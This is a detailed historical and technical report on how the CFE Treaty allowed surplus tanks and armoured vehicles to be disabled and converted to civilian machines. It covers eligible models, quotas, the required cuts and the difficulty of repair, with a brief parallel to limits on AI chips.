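# Converting weapons to civilian use under the CFE Treaty, and what it suggests for AI chips

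## Why the treaty allowed conversion as well as destruction

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE Treaty, set equal ceilings on the heavy non-nuclear weapons of the two Cold War alliances in Europe. The sixteen members of NATO and the six members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990. A state with more weapons than its ceiling allowed had to get rid of the surplus by prescribed procedures while foreign inspectors watched. For most weapons that meant destruction, usually with a cutting torch. For a limited number of tanks and armoured vehicles, the treaty also allowed conversion, in which the state disabled the vehicle and rebuilt it as a bulldozer, a fire engine, a crane or some other civilian machine.

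States began applying the treaty in July 1992 and had forty months from then, until 17 November 1995, to complete their cuts, although the treaty did not formally enter into force until 9 November 1992. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and withdrew on 7 November 2023, and NATO's members then suspended the treaty too (Graef 2024, *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*).

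### What the treaty limited

The limits applied only to the parties' land territory in Europe, from the Atlantic Ocean to the Ural Mountains, including islands, so American tanks in Texas and Soviet tanks in Siberia did not count. According to the preamble, the treaty's purpose was to end disparities between the alliances and to remove the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action (*Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, British government edition, HMSO, 1993).

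The ceilings covered five classes of weapon, usually called treaty-limited equipment: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Only the first two matter for conversion. The treaty defines a battle tank as a tracked armoured fighting vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres calibre that can rotate through 360 degrees. Wheeled vehicles that entered service later and met the other criteria would also count as tanks.

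"Armoured combat vehicle" is the class for most other armoured vehicles with cross-country capability, and it has three subtypes:

- An armoured personnel carrier transports an infantry squad and as a rule has only a light weapon, of less than 20 millimetres calibre.
- An armoured infantry fighting vehicle also transports a squad, but it has a cannon of at least 20 millimetres, and the soldiers can normally fire from inside under armour.
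- A heavy armament combat vehicle has a direct-fire gun of at least 75 millimetres and weighs at least 6 tonnes, yet falls outside the definitions of a tank and of the other two subtypes.

The treaty set the same ceiling for both alliances in each class of weapon, although their arsenals were very different. *Reduction Years*, a chapter in a history of how states carried out the treaty, gives the figures that governments declared at signature. NATO's figures include the weapons of East Germany, which had joined the Federal Republic a few weeks earlier.

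| Class | Ceiling per alliance | NATO holdings | Warsaw Pact holdings | Warsaw Pact surplus | Soviet share of that surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 25,091 | 33,191 | 13,191 | 7,575 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 34,453 | 42,949 | 12,949 | 9,890 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 20,620 | 26,953 | 6,953 | 763 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,939 | 8,372 | 1,572 | 1,461 |
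| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,736 | 1,701 | 0 | 0 |

The Warsaw Pact had to remove 34,665 weapons and NATO had to remove 12,914, most of them East German. In *Budgetary and Military Consequences of the CFE Treaty* (1991), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that, excluding the East German stocks, NATO had to cut about 3,700 weapons, or 6 per cent of its arsenal, compared with more than 30 per cent for the Pact. Most of the Pact's burden fell on the Soviet Union, which accounted for 57 per cent of the surplus tanks and 76 per cent of the surplus armoured combat vehicles, the two classes for which conversion became available.

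Each state also had its own ceilings, below those of its alliance. No state could hold more than about a third of all the equipment in the area, which for tanks meant 13,300. Within that limit, the members of each alliance divided their alliance's total among themselves, and each state notified the others of its ceiling in each class, called its "maximum level for holdings".

### What counted as a reduction

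In the treaty, "reduction" means taking an item off the count by an approved procedure. Under Article VIII, states could use only these procedures to get down to their ceilings. They could not comply by moving surplus tanks into storage, because stored tanks still counted towards the overall limit. States could destroy equipment of any class, or place a small number of items on static display. They could turn tanks, armoured combat vehicles and self-propelled guns into ground targets, and use aircraft and helicopters for ground instruction. They could convert only tanks and armoured combat vehicles to civilian use.

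A state's reduction liability was the number of items in each class that it had to reduce. This number had to be at least the state's holdings at signature or at entry into force, whichever was greater, minus its maximum level for holdings, unless another member of the same alliance took over part of the liability. Each state had to complete a quarter of its reductions in each class within 16 months, 60 per cent within 28 months and all of them within 40 months.

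With few exceptions, a state had to do the work at a reduction site, a clearly designated place whose location it had reported to all the other states in the treaty. A state could name as many sites as it wished but could use no more than twenty at a time, and it had no right to refuse inspectors there.

The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (the Protocol on Reduction) gives detailed instructions for each method. It also sets a general standard in Section I, paragraph 4. Unless the Protocol provides otherwise, states must reduce equipment "so as to preclude their further use or restoration for military purposes".

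Paragraph 1 of the same section makes any one of the listed procedures sufficient, so a state that followed the instructions for cutting up a tank did not have to show separately that it had met the standard in paragraph 4. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Reduction*, the US commentary on the text, calls paragraph 4 a "general legal standard" that would matter where there was doubt about whether a state had complied with the detailed rules. New procedures also had to meet it. States with many weapons to reduce had worried that the agreed methods might prove burdensome, and at their request paragraph 5 let any party propose others. The Joint Consultative Group, the body in which all the parties met to settle disputes and technical questions, had to approve each proposal, and US officials saw that approval as the safeguard that a cheaper method would still meet paragraph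 4.

The words "unless otherwise provided" cover some plain exceptions. A state could, for instance, keep two items of every type in full working order for museums. According to the American commentary, the procedures for destroying a tank are meant to remove its firepower, mobility and armour protection. Conversion is a harder case because a bulldozer has to drive, so only the firepower and armour protection can be removed. Conversion also meets the two halves of the standard by different means. Cuts to the gun and hull guard against restoration, while the only guard against further military use is a rule in Section VIII of the Protocol that converted vehicles may not enter service with a state's conventional armed forces.

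### Who wanted conversion

The idea of converting weapons to civilian use came from the Soviet Union, before the negotiations opened in Vienna in March 1989. In December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced at the United Nations that his country would cut 10,000 tanks from its forces in Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union without waiting for a treaty. On 18 January 1989 he added that half of them would be destroyed and half converted to civilian use.

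Soviet officers then gave several accounts of what this meant, which are collected in the US National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989). In May 1989 the chief of staff of Soviet forces in East Germany announced that 1,000 tanks were already beyond the Urals, where they would become bulldozers. A General Staff spokesman said that steelworks would melt down the worn-out tanks and that newer ones would become tractors. Another general said that 5,000 tanks would be used as towing vehicles or for target practice. The chief of the General Staff reserved the option of keeping the equipment.

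The analysts found these statements too inconsistent to show how many tanks Moscow meant to dismantle. They also observed that the army was using the tanks it brought home from Eastern Europe to replace older models in units and depots, rather than destroying them. They still judged the withdrawal to be real and militarily significant, but a Western negotiator who read this record had good reason to distrust a vague promise to convert tanks into tractors.

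*Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (Houser 1990), a report for the US Department of Energy, compares the two alliances' draft treaties from early 1990. NATO's draft allowed reduction only "by means of destruction" (Article XII), while the Warsaw Pact's allowed both "elimination" and "conversion", with separate sites for each (Article XIV). The Warsaw Pact's draft also allowed reduction at points of exit from the treaty area, but the final list of methods did not include this.

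NATO's draft protocol on destruction, dated April 1990, was unfinished, with only a note that the cutting procedures for tanks were still to come. The omission of conversion would prove little by itself, but it looks deliberate when read with Article XII, because the draft allowed for static display and accidental losses but not for civilian reuse of whole vehicles. The protocol's opening paragraph already included the idea behind the later general standard, that the procedures should rule out restoring the weapons.

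The fullest statement of the Soviet case is in the negotiating directives that the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Soviet Communist Party, approved on 16 May 1990 for talks with US Secretary of State James Baker (CC CPSU Politburo, 1990). Soviet negotiators were to explain that some of the surplus weapons would go to peaceful uses. They were to accept that no procedure should allow anyone to recover these weapons as combat units, so the two sides agreed on irreversibility in principle. They were then to make two requests, one about time and one about money.

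Because the Soviet Union had so much equipment to dispose of, the directives proposed letting it first deactivate some of the equipment and store it temporarily under international supervision, then destroy or convert it over one to three years. The negotiators were also to ask the United States to cooperate in developing disposal methods that were economically feasible and caused little pollution. They could suggest joint Soviet-American companies that would convert arms for profit and find uses for the leftover parts and materials.

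These directives are a script for a meeting, so they are better evidence of the argument Moscow chose to make than of everything its generals had in mind. Still, the final text supports the view that time mattered. American officials wrote in the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Reduction* that conversion "was supported primarily by the Soviet Union", and that the Soviet side had argued for counting a vehicle as reduced once it was disabled, so that it could meet its liability within the forty months. The Soviet side won this point, and a tank or armoured combat vehicle left the count once workers had finished the disabling cuts and the state had notified the others, even if the vehicle had not yet been rebuilt. Tanks still had to be rebuilt within the forty months, but the limit for armoured combat vehicles, where the Soviet surplus was largest, was 64 months. Those two extra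 years fall in the middle of the one-to-three-year range in the Politburo's directives.

The economic argument for conversion is weaker than it first appears. A state still had to pay for the cutting that disabled a weapon, and rebuilding was an additional expense, so conversion made financial sense only if the finished machine was worth more than the rebuilding cost. Disposal was certainly a burden. *Cost of TLE Reductions*, from the same history of the treaty, records a Ukrainian deputy defence minister's complaint in 1992 that destroying a single T-54 tank cost over 7,000 roubles, and an estimate by Belarus of $33 million for 3,758 weapons, nearly $9,000 apiece. But when Ukraine, Russia, Belarus and Germany petitioned the Joint Consultative Group that December, they asked for cheaper ways to reduce their equipment, and the changes that followed were simpler methods of destruction.

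NATO accepted conversion with conditions. The treaty capped the number of conversions and listed the vehicle types and civilian purposes that qualified. States had to keep reporting a disabled vehicle in the annual exchange of information until they had finished converting it or destroyed it. By the time these rules applied, the Soviet Union had dissolved. Eight successor states had agreed at Tashkent in May 1992 to divide its equipment, along with the obligation to reduce it.

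### The parallel with AI chips

An AI accelerator is a chip, such as a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), built for the arithmetic of training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and inference runs the finished model. An international agreement that limited the accelerators available for certain kinds of AI work would have to settle what happens to the chips above the limit. Their owners could destroy them, which would waste costly hardware with many harmless uses, or keep them in some altered or supervised form for permitted civilian work. The CFE negotiators faced that choice with tanks, and they had to decide how much of a tank its owner had to remove or destroy before keeping the rest.

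## Choosing which vehicles to convert, into what, and how many

Section VIII of the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* listed the models of surplus vehicle that states could convert and the civilian purposes they could convert them to, and set a quota for each state.

### The eligible vehicles

The Protocol names nine models. *Verification of the CFE Treaty*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991), classifies six as tanks and three as armoured combat vehicles.

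The tanks were the T-54, T-55, T-62, T-64, T-72 and Leopard 1. The T-54 and the closely related T-55 were Soviet tanks from the first fifteen years after the Second World War, with 100-millimetre guns. The T-62 followed in the early 1960s with a larger gun. The T-64 and T-72 were still in front-line Soviet service when the treaty was negotiated. The Leopard 1, a West German tank of the 1960s, was the only Western vehicle on the list.

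The armoured combat vehicles were the BMP-1, BTR-60 and OT-64. The BMP-1 is a tracked Soviet vehicle with a 73-millimetre gun, which makes it an armoured infantry fighting vehicle under the treaty. The Soviet-designed BTR-60 and the OT-64, which Czechoslovakia and Poland built, are eight-wheeled armoured personnel carriers.

Most of the equipment that the treaty limited was not eligible for conversion. According to Koulik and Kokoski, the treaty's catalogue contains 24 types of tank and 80 types of armoured combat vehicle. The conversion list had nine types. It left out the T-80, the newest Soviet tank, and every American, British and French model. Eight of the nine came from Warsaw Pact factories, which fits the evidence that the Soviet Union was the main supporter of conversion.

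The list named vehicle models rather than setting technical criteria, so an inspector only had to recognise the model, and nobody had to judge whether a particular vehicle was suited to civilian work. But a state with a surplus of an unlisted model could not convert any of those vehicles unless the other parties agreed to extend the list.

### The permitted purposes

A state could turn these vehicles into any of fourteen kinds of civilian machine, which fall roughly into four groups:

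- for towing and transport: general-purpose prime movers (heavy towing tractors), tracked prime movers that break ice, and transportation vehicles
- for building, mining and drilling: bulldozers, cranes, quarry vehicles, machines that crush minerals finely, and oil rig vehicles
- for emergencies: fire engines, rescue vehicles, vehicles for evacuating casualties, and vehicles that clean up spilt oil or chemicals
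- for other work: power unit vehicles and environmental vehicles

Section VIII does not define any of these terms or specify which models could be converted for which purposes, so a state could choose any combination that made engineering sense. The state had to announce its choice before work started.

Several of the purposes have military counterparts. Armies use prime movers to tow artillery, bulldozers to clear obstacles, and turretless tanks to recover damaged vehicles, and they also need to evacuate casualties. "Transportation vehicles" is the loosest entry. The BTR-60 was built for transport, so one converted for that purpose would do much the same job as before, without the armour over its crew compartment.

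The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Reduction*, an American account, acknowledges that several items on the list could have military uses, but reports that the negotiators clearly understood the converted vehicles to be for civilian use only. In the protocol's text, that understanding rests on the word "non-military" and on the ban on service with conventional armed forces. A crane or a towing tractor was therefore acceptable because of who would own and use it; its design offered much less assurance of civilian use.

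### Changing the lists

The parties could change both lists through the Joint Consultative Group, which worked by consensus. Section VIII classes such changes as "minor matters of a technical nature", so the Group could adopt them itself, whereas larger changes to the treaty required a formal amendment. Section VIII gives the Group no similar power over the quotas. A longer list therefore gave a state more models to choose from without letting it convert more vehicles, which helps to explain why the drafters could treat the lists as a technical matter.

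The Joint Consultative Group (1993) used this power on 12 October of that year to add the PT-76, a light amphibious Soviet tank with a 76-millimetre gun, to the list. At about 14 tonnes, the PT-76 is too light to be a battle tank under the treaty and counts as a heavy armament combat vehicle. Section VIII had included cutting instructions for that subtype from the start, although the original list contained none. The decision still included a cutting procedure written for the PT-76.

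On 3 May the following year, the Joint Consultative Group (1994) added the T-34, a Soviet tank from the Second World War. Its one-sentence decision set no special procedure, so the ordinary cuts for tanks applied. Both additions were old designs of little value to a modern army. The Group also approved new methods of destroying tanks and armoured combat vehicles in May 1993 and artillery in March 1994, but these did not change the conversion lists.

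### The quota

Each state decided for itself how many vehicles to convert, up to a limit that depended on its maximum level for holdings, the ceiling it had notified when it signed the treaty. For tanks, the limit was 5.7 per cent of the ceiling and no more than 750, or 150 tanks if that was greater. For armoured combat vehicles, it was 15 per cent of the ceiling and no more than 3,000, or 150 vehicles if that was greater. If M is the state's ceiling in the class, the rule is:

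- tank quota = the greater of 150 and the smaller of 0.057 × M and 750
- armoured combat vehicle quota = the greater of 150 and the smaller of 0.15 × M and 3,000

The Soviet ceilings were 13,150 tanks and 20,000 armoured combat vehicles. The percentages therefore give 749.55 tanks and 3,000 armoured combat vehicles, almost exactly the same as the caps. The cap on armoured combat vehicles could never reduce the number a state was allowed to convert, because the treaty did not let any single state hold more than 20,000 of them.

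The negotiators may well have agreed on round numbers for the Soviet Union first and then expressed them as percentages that could apply to everyone, such as the 5.7 per cent for tanks. The treaty would have allowed one state up to 13,300 tanks, but on 3 November 1990, about two weeks before the signing, the Warsaw Pact's foreign ministers settled on 13,150 for the Soviet Union. A quota of 750 is 5.7 per cent of 13,150 but 5.6 per cent of 13,300.

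The table below applies the rule to five states, using the ceilings and required cuts that Koulik and Kokoski give and rounding down to whole vehicles.

| State | Tank ceiling | Tanks to reduce | Tank quota | Armoured combat vehicle ceiling | Armoured combat vehicles to reduce | Armoured combat vehicle quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 13,150 | 7,575 | 749 | 20,000 | 9,890 | 3,000 |
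| Germany | 4,166 | 2,834 | 237 | 3,446 | 5,474 | 516 |
| Poland | 1,730 | 1,120 | 150 | 2,150 | 227 | 322 |
| Romania | 1,375 | 1,476 | 150 | 2,100 | 1,003 | 315 |
| Hungary | 835 | 510 | 150 | 1,700 | 20 | 255 |

If the Soviet Union had used its whole quota, it would have converted about 10 per cent of its surplus tanks and 30 per cent of its surplus armoured combat vehicles. It would still have had to deal with more than 6,800 vehicles in each class by other means, so conversion could only supplement destruction, especially for tanks.

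For Poland, 5.7 per cent of 1,730 tanks is just under 99, so the minimum of 150 applied, and Poland could convert about 13 per cent of its surplus tanks. Its quota for armoured combat vehicles was 15 per cent of 2,150, or 322, but it had to remove only 227. It could therefore have converted its entire surplus in that class if all the vehicles were eligible models. The minimum for tanks raised the quota of any state with a ceiling below about 2,630, which meant every party except the Soviet Union, Germany, the United States and Turkey.

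As Poland's position shows, the rule oddly based each state's quota on how many weapons it could keep, regardless of how many it had to remove. Germany, which had inherited the East German arsenal, had to remove 5,474 armoured combat vehicles, far more than Poland, but could convert less than a tenth of them. If the aim had been to help the states with the heaviest disposal burden, a percentage of the reduction liability would have done so more directly. But using the ceiling had the advantage that each state had already notified it at signature.

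### The quota after the Soviet Union dissolved

The break-up of the Soviet Union made the rule harder to apply. In May 1992, the eight successor states signed the *Agreement on the Principles and Procedures for the Implementation of the Treaty* at Tashkent. It gave Russia a ceiling of 6,400 tanks and 11,480 armoured combat vehicles, Ukraine 4,080 and 5,050, and Belarus 1,800 and 2,600. Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia were each allowed 220 of each, and Moldova 210 of each. Kazakhstan's ceiling within the treaty area was zero.

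The successors also divided the Soviet allowances for bridge-laying vehicles and for certain reconnaissance helicopters, but the agreement does not mention the conversion quota. The following month, all the parties signed the *Final Document of the Extraordinary Conference of the States Parties* (1992) in Oslo to bring the new states into the treaty. That document does not mention the quota either.

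This left two possible readings. Section VIII bases a state's quota on the ceiling it notified "at the signature of the Treaty", in November 1990. The Soviet Union had notified a ceiling by then, but its eight successors had not. On one reading, the successors therefore shared a single quota of 749 tanks and 3,000 armoured combat vehicles.

Alternatively, each successor could apply the formula to its own ceiling, as a party in its own right. Russia could then convert 364 tanks and Ukraine 232, while the minimum of 150 would apply to each of the other six, even Kazakhstan. The total would be 1,496 tanks, twice the Soviet quota. For armoured combat vehicles, the same calculation gives 1,722 for Russia, 757 for Ukraine, 390 for Belarus and 150 for each of the others, or 3,619 in all.

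The Oslo document offers some support for separate quotas. The parties stated that the eight states together could hold no more than 100 of the reconnaissance helicopters, so they could have preserved a shared Soviet limit on conversions too. But they may have overlooked conversion. Whether or not they intended separate quotas, a minimum meant for small states could double the permitted number of tank conversions once a large state divided, even if the number of tanks stayed the same.

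The quota also applied only to reductions under the treaty. In 1991, the Soviet government separately promised to destroy or convert to civilian equipment at least 6,000 tanks and 1,500 armoured combat vehicles east of the Urals, outside the treaty area, by the end of 1995 (*Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1992). That is eight times as many tanks as it could convert under the treaty, although the promise did not specify how many it would convert rather than destroy.

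### Other ways to avoid scrapping

Conversion was the treaty's most generous alternative to scrapping tanks and armoured combat vehicles, and the only one that left a state with a working civilian machine.

A state could put weapons on static display, up to the greater of eight items or 1 per cent of its ceiling in each class. The Soviet limits would have been 131 tanks and 200 armoured combat vehicles. Workers had to make the fuel tanks unusable and then either remove the engine and transmission and damage their mounts, or fill the engine compartment with concrete or resin. A displayed tank could keep its hull armour because it could no longer move.

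The limit for ground targets was 2.5 per cent of the ceiling, or 328 tanks and 500 armoured combat vehicles for the Soviet Union. Workers had to disable the gun and cut away the parts of the hull that held the final drives, the gears that turn the tracks. The vehicle could then no longer move, but it still served a military purpose on a firing range. If the Soviet Union had made full use of display, targets and conversion, it could have spared about 16 per cent of its surplus tanks and 37 per cent of its surplus armoured combat vehicles from destruction.

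Koulik and Kokoski also describe modification, which applied to only one type of vehicle, the MT-LB, a lightly armoured Soviet carrier that could serve as an artillery tractor or an armoured personnel carrier. To take one off the count, workers removed the infantry squad's left-hand seats and welded ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points, so that it could no longer carry a squad. They did not have to do this at a reduction site. The Soviet Union pledged to modify all its personnel-carrier versions in the treaty area.

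An MT-LB with welded racks remained a military vehicle and could still tow guns. The treaty allowed this light alteration because it limited armoured personnel carriers but not artillery tractors. A converted BTR-60 had to lose much more of its structure, even though its new owner was supposed to be a civilian.

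## Removing the military features from tanks and armoured vehicles

Before a surplus vehicle could be rebuilt as a bulldozer or a crane, workers had to disable it at a reduction site. Section VIII, paragraph 6 of the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* lists the steps, with one procedure for battle tanks and another for armoured combat vehicles. The steps remove or damage the gun and part of the armour but leave the engine, the transmission and the tracks or wheels intact.

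The state had to bring a complete vehicle to the site, with the hull, turret and main gun still assembled. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Reduction*, this rule prevented states from collecting parts of derelict vehicles and presenting them as a weapon they had already taken apart. The state could keep parts that the Protocol did not list for destruction, including machine guns with a calibre below 20 millimetres. *Reductions*, an illustrated account of the treaty's methods, notes that it could also keep communication systems.

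The Protocol specified the result of each step and let the state choose the tools. Workers could use a torch or a saw, provided the cut was in the right place and long enough. An inspector could check both with a tape measure.

### Disabling a tank: the T-55

The T-55 is a good example because detailed descriptions exist of the T-54, which has almost the same hull, turret and gun. The CIA's *Additional Handbooks on the Parts and Use of the T-54 Tank* (1960) are translations of Soviet manuals for the T-54, which weighs 36 tonnes and has a crew of four. The driver sits at the front, the other three sit in the turret in the middle, and the engine and gearbox are at the rear.

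**Weapon-support equipment.** Workers removed any special equipment on the chassis that the weapons needed to operate. The Protocol does not name this equipment, but on a T-55 it would presumably include the ammunition racks in the hull.

**Turret.** Workers then lifted off the turret, the armoured housing that carries the gun and rotates to aim it. On the T-54 it is a steel casting that turns on a ring of ball bearings about 1.8 metres across. Without it the hull has no main weapon, but the turret can still be used as one. The Soviet Armour Blog (2017) describes how the Soviet Union took apart many early T-54s in the mid-1960s and used their turrets as pillboxes along the Chinese border and as coastal guns in the Far East. The Protocol therefore required workers to disable the gun as well.

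**Breech.** The breech is the rear end of the gun, where the crew loads it. A heavy steel housing called the breech ring surrounds the back of the gun tube, and a breech block slides across inside the ring to close the tube for firing. Workers could either weld the block to the ring in at least two places, so that nobody could open the breech to load a round, or cut through at least one side of the ring, along the cavity that holds the block, so that the ring could no longer withstand the force of firing.

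The handbook's figures allow a rough estimate of that force. The gun fires a 15.88-kilogram armour-piercing shell at 895 metres per second, giving it a kinetic energy of ½ × 15.88 × 895², or about 6.4 million joules. Dividing this by the barrel length of 5.6 metres gives an average force of about 1.1 million newtons, equal to the weight of three T-54s, and the peak force is higher.

**Gun tube.** Workers had to cut the tube in two no more than 100 millimetres from the breech ring. This put the cut at the thick rear end of the tube, in or close to the chamber that holds the cartridge, where the pressure is greatest. The limit also ruled out a cut near the muzzle, which would have left a shorter gun that might still fire.

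According to the American commentary, the negotiators wanted both the tube and the breech of an artillery piece destroyed because some guns have replaceable tubes. A state that destroyed only the tube could fit a spare to the surviving breech. The same reasoning applies to a tank gun.

A gun's **trunnions** are two short pivots, one on each side, that let it tilt up and down and transfer its recoil to the turret. Workers had to cut through one trunnion and its mount in the turret. Cutting the mount prevents a state from simply putting a new gun in the old turret.

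**Hull armour.** The last step was to cut open the front of the hull. Workers had to remove the hull roof from the glacis (the sloping front armour plate) back to the middle of the turret aperture (the large round hole beneath the turret), along with at least the top 200 millimetres of the adjoining side armour. They also had to cut the glacis at the same height and remove at least its upper third. If a third of the plate reached more than 200 millimetres below the roof, the whole cut had to be deeper.

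The minimum depth for the T-64 and T-72 was only 100 millimetres. The Protocol does not explain the difference. It may be that the glacis on these tanks lies closer to the horizontal, so a shallower cut removes a comparable share of the plate.

On a T-55, this step removes the front half of the rim that supports the turret, about 2.9 of its 5.7 metres. It also removes the roof over the driver, including his hatch, so the builders of the civilian machine would have to give him a new cab or cover. But most of the side armour and the lower front armour stays in place, so anyone in the hull would still have some protection from fire at ground level.

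### Disabling an armoured combat vehicle: the BMP-1 and BTR-60

Most of these vehicles carry infantry, so the armour cut is designed to expose the compartment where the soldiers sit, which the Protocol calls the "assault crew compartment". The position of the engine determines where workers make the cut:

- If the engine is at the rear, they remove the roof from the glacis back to the bulkhead, the internal wall in front of the engine and transmission, together with the adjoining side and front armour.
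- If the engine is at the front, they remove the roof from the bulkhead to the back of the vehicle, together with the adjoining side armour.

In both cases the cut must reach at least 300 millimetres below the top of the crew compartment, which is deeper than the cut on a tank. The armour around the engine stays in place.

Workers must also remove any weapon-support equipment from the chassis. For armoured infantry fighting vehicles and heavy armament combat vehicles, they must then take off the turret and disable the gun much as they would a tank's. The rules for the breech are slightly easier because they add the option of cutting its casing into two roughly equal parts.

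**The BMP-1** is an infantry fighting vehicle with its engine at the front, beside the driver, so both the armour rules and the gun rules apply. Workers lift off the turret, disable the breech, cut the gun tube within 100 millimetres of the breech ring, and cut one trunnion and its mount. They then remove the whole roof behind the engine bulkhead and the top 300 millimetres of the sides. This removes the entire ring that supports the turret, whereas a T-55 keeps the rear half of its ring.

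The rule for front-engined vehicles does not mention the front armour, so the BMP-1 keeps it. The driver sits beside the engine, ahead of where the cut begins, and on a natural reading of the rule the armour around him stays too. The soldiers' compartment behind him is left open, with low sides.

**The BTR-60** is a wheeled personnel carrier with two engines at the rear. Workers have to remove the roof between the glacis and the engine bulkhead, along with the top 300 millimetres of the side and front armour, which leaves the whole crew and passenger compartment open.

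Some versions of the BTR-60 have a small turret with a 14.5-millimetre and a 7.62-millimetre machine gun. Removing the roof means taking this turret off, but the Protocol does not require the state to damage it. The state could keep the turrets of personnel carriers armed only with machine guns, and could salvage any machine gun with a calibre below 20 millimetres. After the cuts, the owner of one of these vehicles would have a drivable hull, a separate, intact turret and two working machine guns.

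Cutting off the roof does not stop the vehicle from carrying soldiers either. The first version of the BTR-60 was open-topped, so its designers evidently accepted a personnel carrier without overhead armour. Converting that version would remove only the upper edge of its walls.

### The special procedure for the PT-76

In October 1993 the Joint Consultative Group wrote a compulsory procedure for the PT-76. Although the PT-76 counts as an armoured combat vehicle, it is built like a small tank and has no compartment for an infantry squad. Under the ordinary rule for rear-engined vehicles, workers would have had to remove the roof back to the engine bulkhead and cut 300 millimetres down the sides.

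The new procedure follows the pattern of the tank rules instead. Workers remove the part of the roof between the glacis and the middle of the turret aperture, at least 100 millimetres of the side armour, and at least the upper third of the glacis. They also remove the turret and disable the breech and one trunnion in the usual way.

The rules for the gun tube are looser than those for other conversions. The decision lists three options: cutting the tube in two within 100 millimetres of the breech ring, cutting it in two within 500 millimetres of the ring, or cutting a slot through it at least 100 millimetres long and no more than 500 millimetres from the ring. The first option is redundant, since any cut within 100 millimetres is also within 500. A slot leaves the tube in one piece but lets the propellant gas escape, so the gun cannot fire normally.

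### How hard the damage would be to repair

Some of these steps, taken individually, are easy to reverse. The Protocol requires workers to remove the weapon-support equipment but not to destroy it, so an owner who kept it could put it back. Lifting off a turret is routine maintenance, and the CIA's handbook describes hooks on the T-54's turret for this purpose.

Welding the breech block is the weakest of the measures against the gun. A mechanic could grind out two welds, but would then have to restore a precise fit. The handbook requires that the rim of the cartridge case and the gap behind it together measure no more than 6.5 millimetres, and that one catch in the opening mechanism fit too tightly to admit a 0.05-millimetre gauge.

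A cut breech ring or gun tube is much harder to repair. The handbook's breech repairs are mostly small jobs, such as changing a spring, filing down a dent or building up a worn edge with a few millimetres of weld metal. Rejoining a tube would require a weld that could withstand the full pressure of firing and keep the bore straight and smooth.

An owner would do better to replace the whole gun than to repair a cut one. The T-54's gun was easy to replace because the hull roof has four covered openings for the equipment that mechanics used to mount and remove the gun. Cutting up a gun is therefore only a partial safeguard against a state that has spare guns.

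A replacement gun still needs a turret with two sound trunnion mounts. On the T-54 these are brackets on a frame welded inside the turret. A well-equipped workshop could probably weld in a new bracket and align it, but taking a complete turret from another tank would be simpler.

The cut through the hull roof is therefore the most important one on a tank, because it also makes a replacement turret hard to fit. The handbook describes the T-54's hull as a rigid welded box that takes all the loads from driving and firing the gun. The turret's bearing sits in a groove in the roof plate. To restore the hull, a workshop would have to weld in a new section of thick plate, cut the missing half of the groove, and get it level and round enough for a heavy turret to turn smoothly. That is a job for a tank factory or a major repair plant and would be hard to do in the field.

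Welding also softens hardened armour near the joint, and the steel then needs heat treatment to recover its strength. Mechanics who built up the worn edge of a small firing part had to harden it at 850°C and then temper it at 450 to 500°C, according to the handbook. Treating the seams of an entire hull would be far more difficult. This makes full restoration harder, but a state in urgent need might accept weaker armour along the seams.

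The lighter vehicles are easier to repair because their armour is thin. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gives the BMP-1's maximum hull thickness as 19 millimetres. According to Tanks Encyclopedia's *The IFV that started it all*, its roof could stop only small-arms fire and shrapnel. An ordinary steel fabricator could weld on a new roof, but a BMP-1 would also need a turret ring and a working turret and gun.

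The BTR-60 would be the easiest of the three to restore. It has no heavy gun to replace, and its owner may still have the original turret. A new roof with an opening for that turret would restore most of the vehicle's military value. Section VIII does not limit the kind of steel a state could use to cover the opening during final conversion, so even a sturdy civilian roof could restore some of the lost protection.

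### Conversion compared with destruction by severing

States that wanted to scrap a tank could choose "destruction by severing", which meant cutting it up at specified points. The steps for the weapon-support equipment, turret, breech, gun tube and trunnion were the same as in conversion, but the steps for the hull were different.

To destroy a tank, workers had to cut out the parts of both hull sides that hold the final drive gears. On the T-54, the housings for these gears are welded into the rear of the hull. Once workers cut them out, the tank cannot move under its own power, and nobody can simply bolt in replacements. The owner could still remove the engine and use it elsewhere.

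Workers also had to cut two sections from the rim of the turret aperture, one at the front and one at the rear. Each had to span at least 60 degrees and extend at least 200 millimetres outwards. Together they make up at least a third of the rim, or about 1.9 metres on a T-55, whereas conversion removes half the rim. Severing requires no other cuts to the front roof or the glacis. A converted T-55 therefore loses more of its frontal armour and turret support than a severed one, but it can still drive.

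The contrast is greater for a BTR-60. To destroy one, workers removed any weapon-support equipment and cut out the parts of the hull where the front wheels' final gearboxes are mounted. They did not have to open the roof over the soldiers.

| Part | T-55, conversion | T-55, severing | BTR-60, conversion | BTR-60, severing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main gun | Disabled | Disabled | None | None |
| Turret | Off, one trunnion mount cut | Off, one trunnion mount cut | Off if fitted, owner may keep it | No cut required, owner may keep it |
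| Hull roof | Open from glacis to mid-aperture | Two sections cut from turret rim | Open over crew and passengers | Intact except near front gearboxes |
| Front armour | At least upper third of glacis gone | Intact | Top 300 mm gone | Intact except near front gearboxes |
| Final drives | Intact | Cut out on both sides | Intact | Front gearbox mounts cut out |
| Engine and transmission | Intact | Owner may salvage them | Intact | Owner may salvage them |

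The table shows the original 1990 rules. The Joint Consultative Group (1993) added cheaper options for destruction on 11 May 1993. A state could then cut out one final drive and one section of a tank's turret rim, instead of two of each. It could cut a tank's gun tube up to 200 millimetres from the breech ring, or make a slot in the tube at least 150 millimetres long within a metre of the ring.

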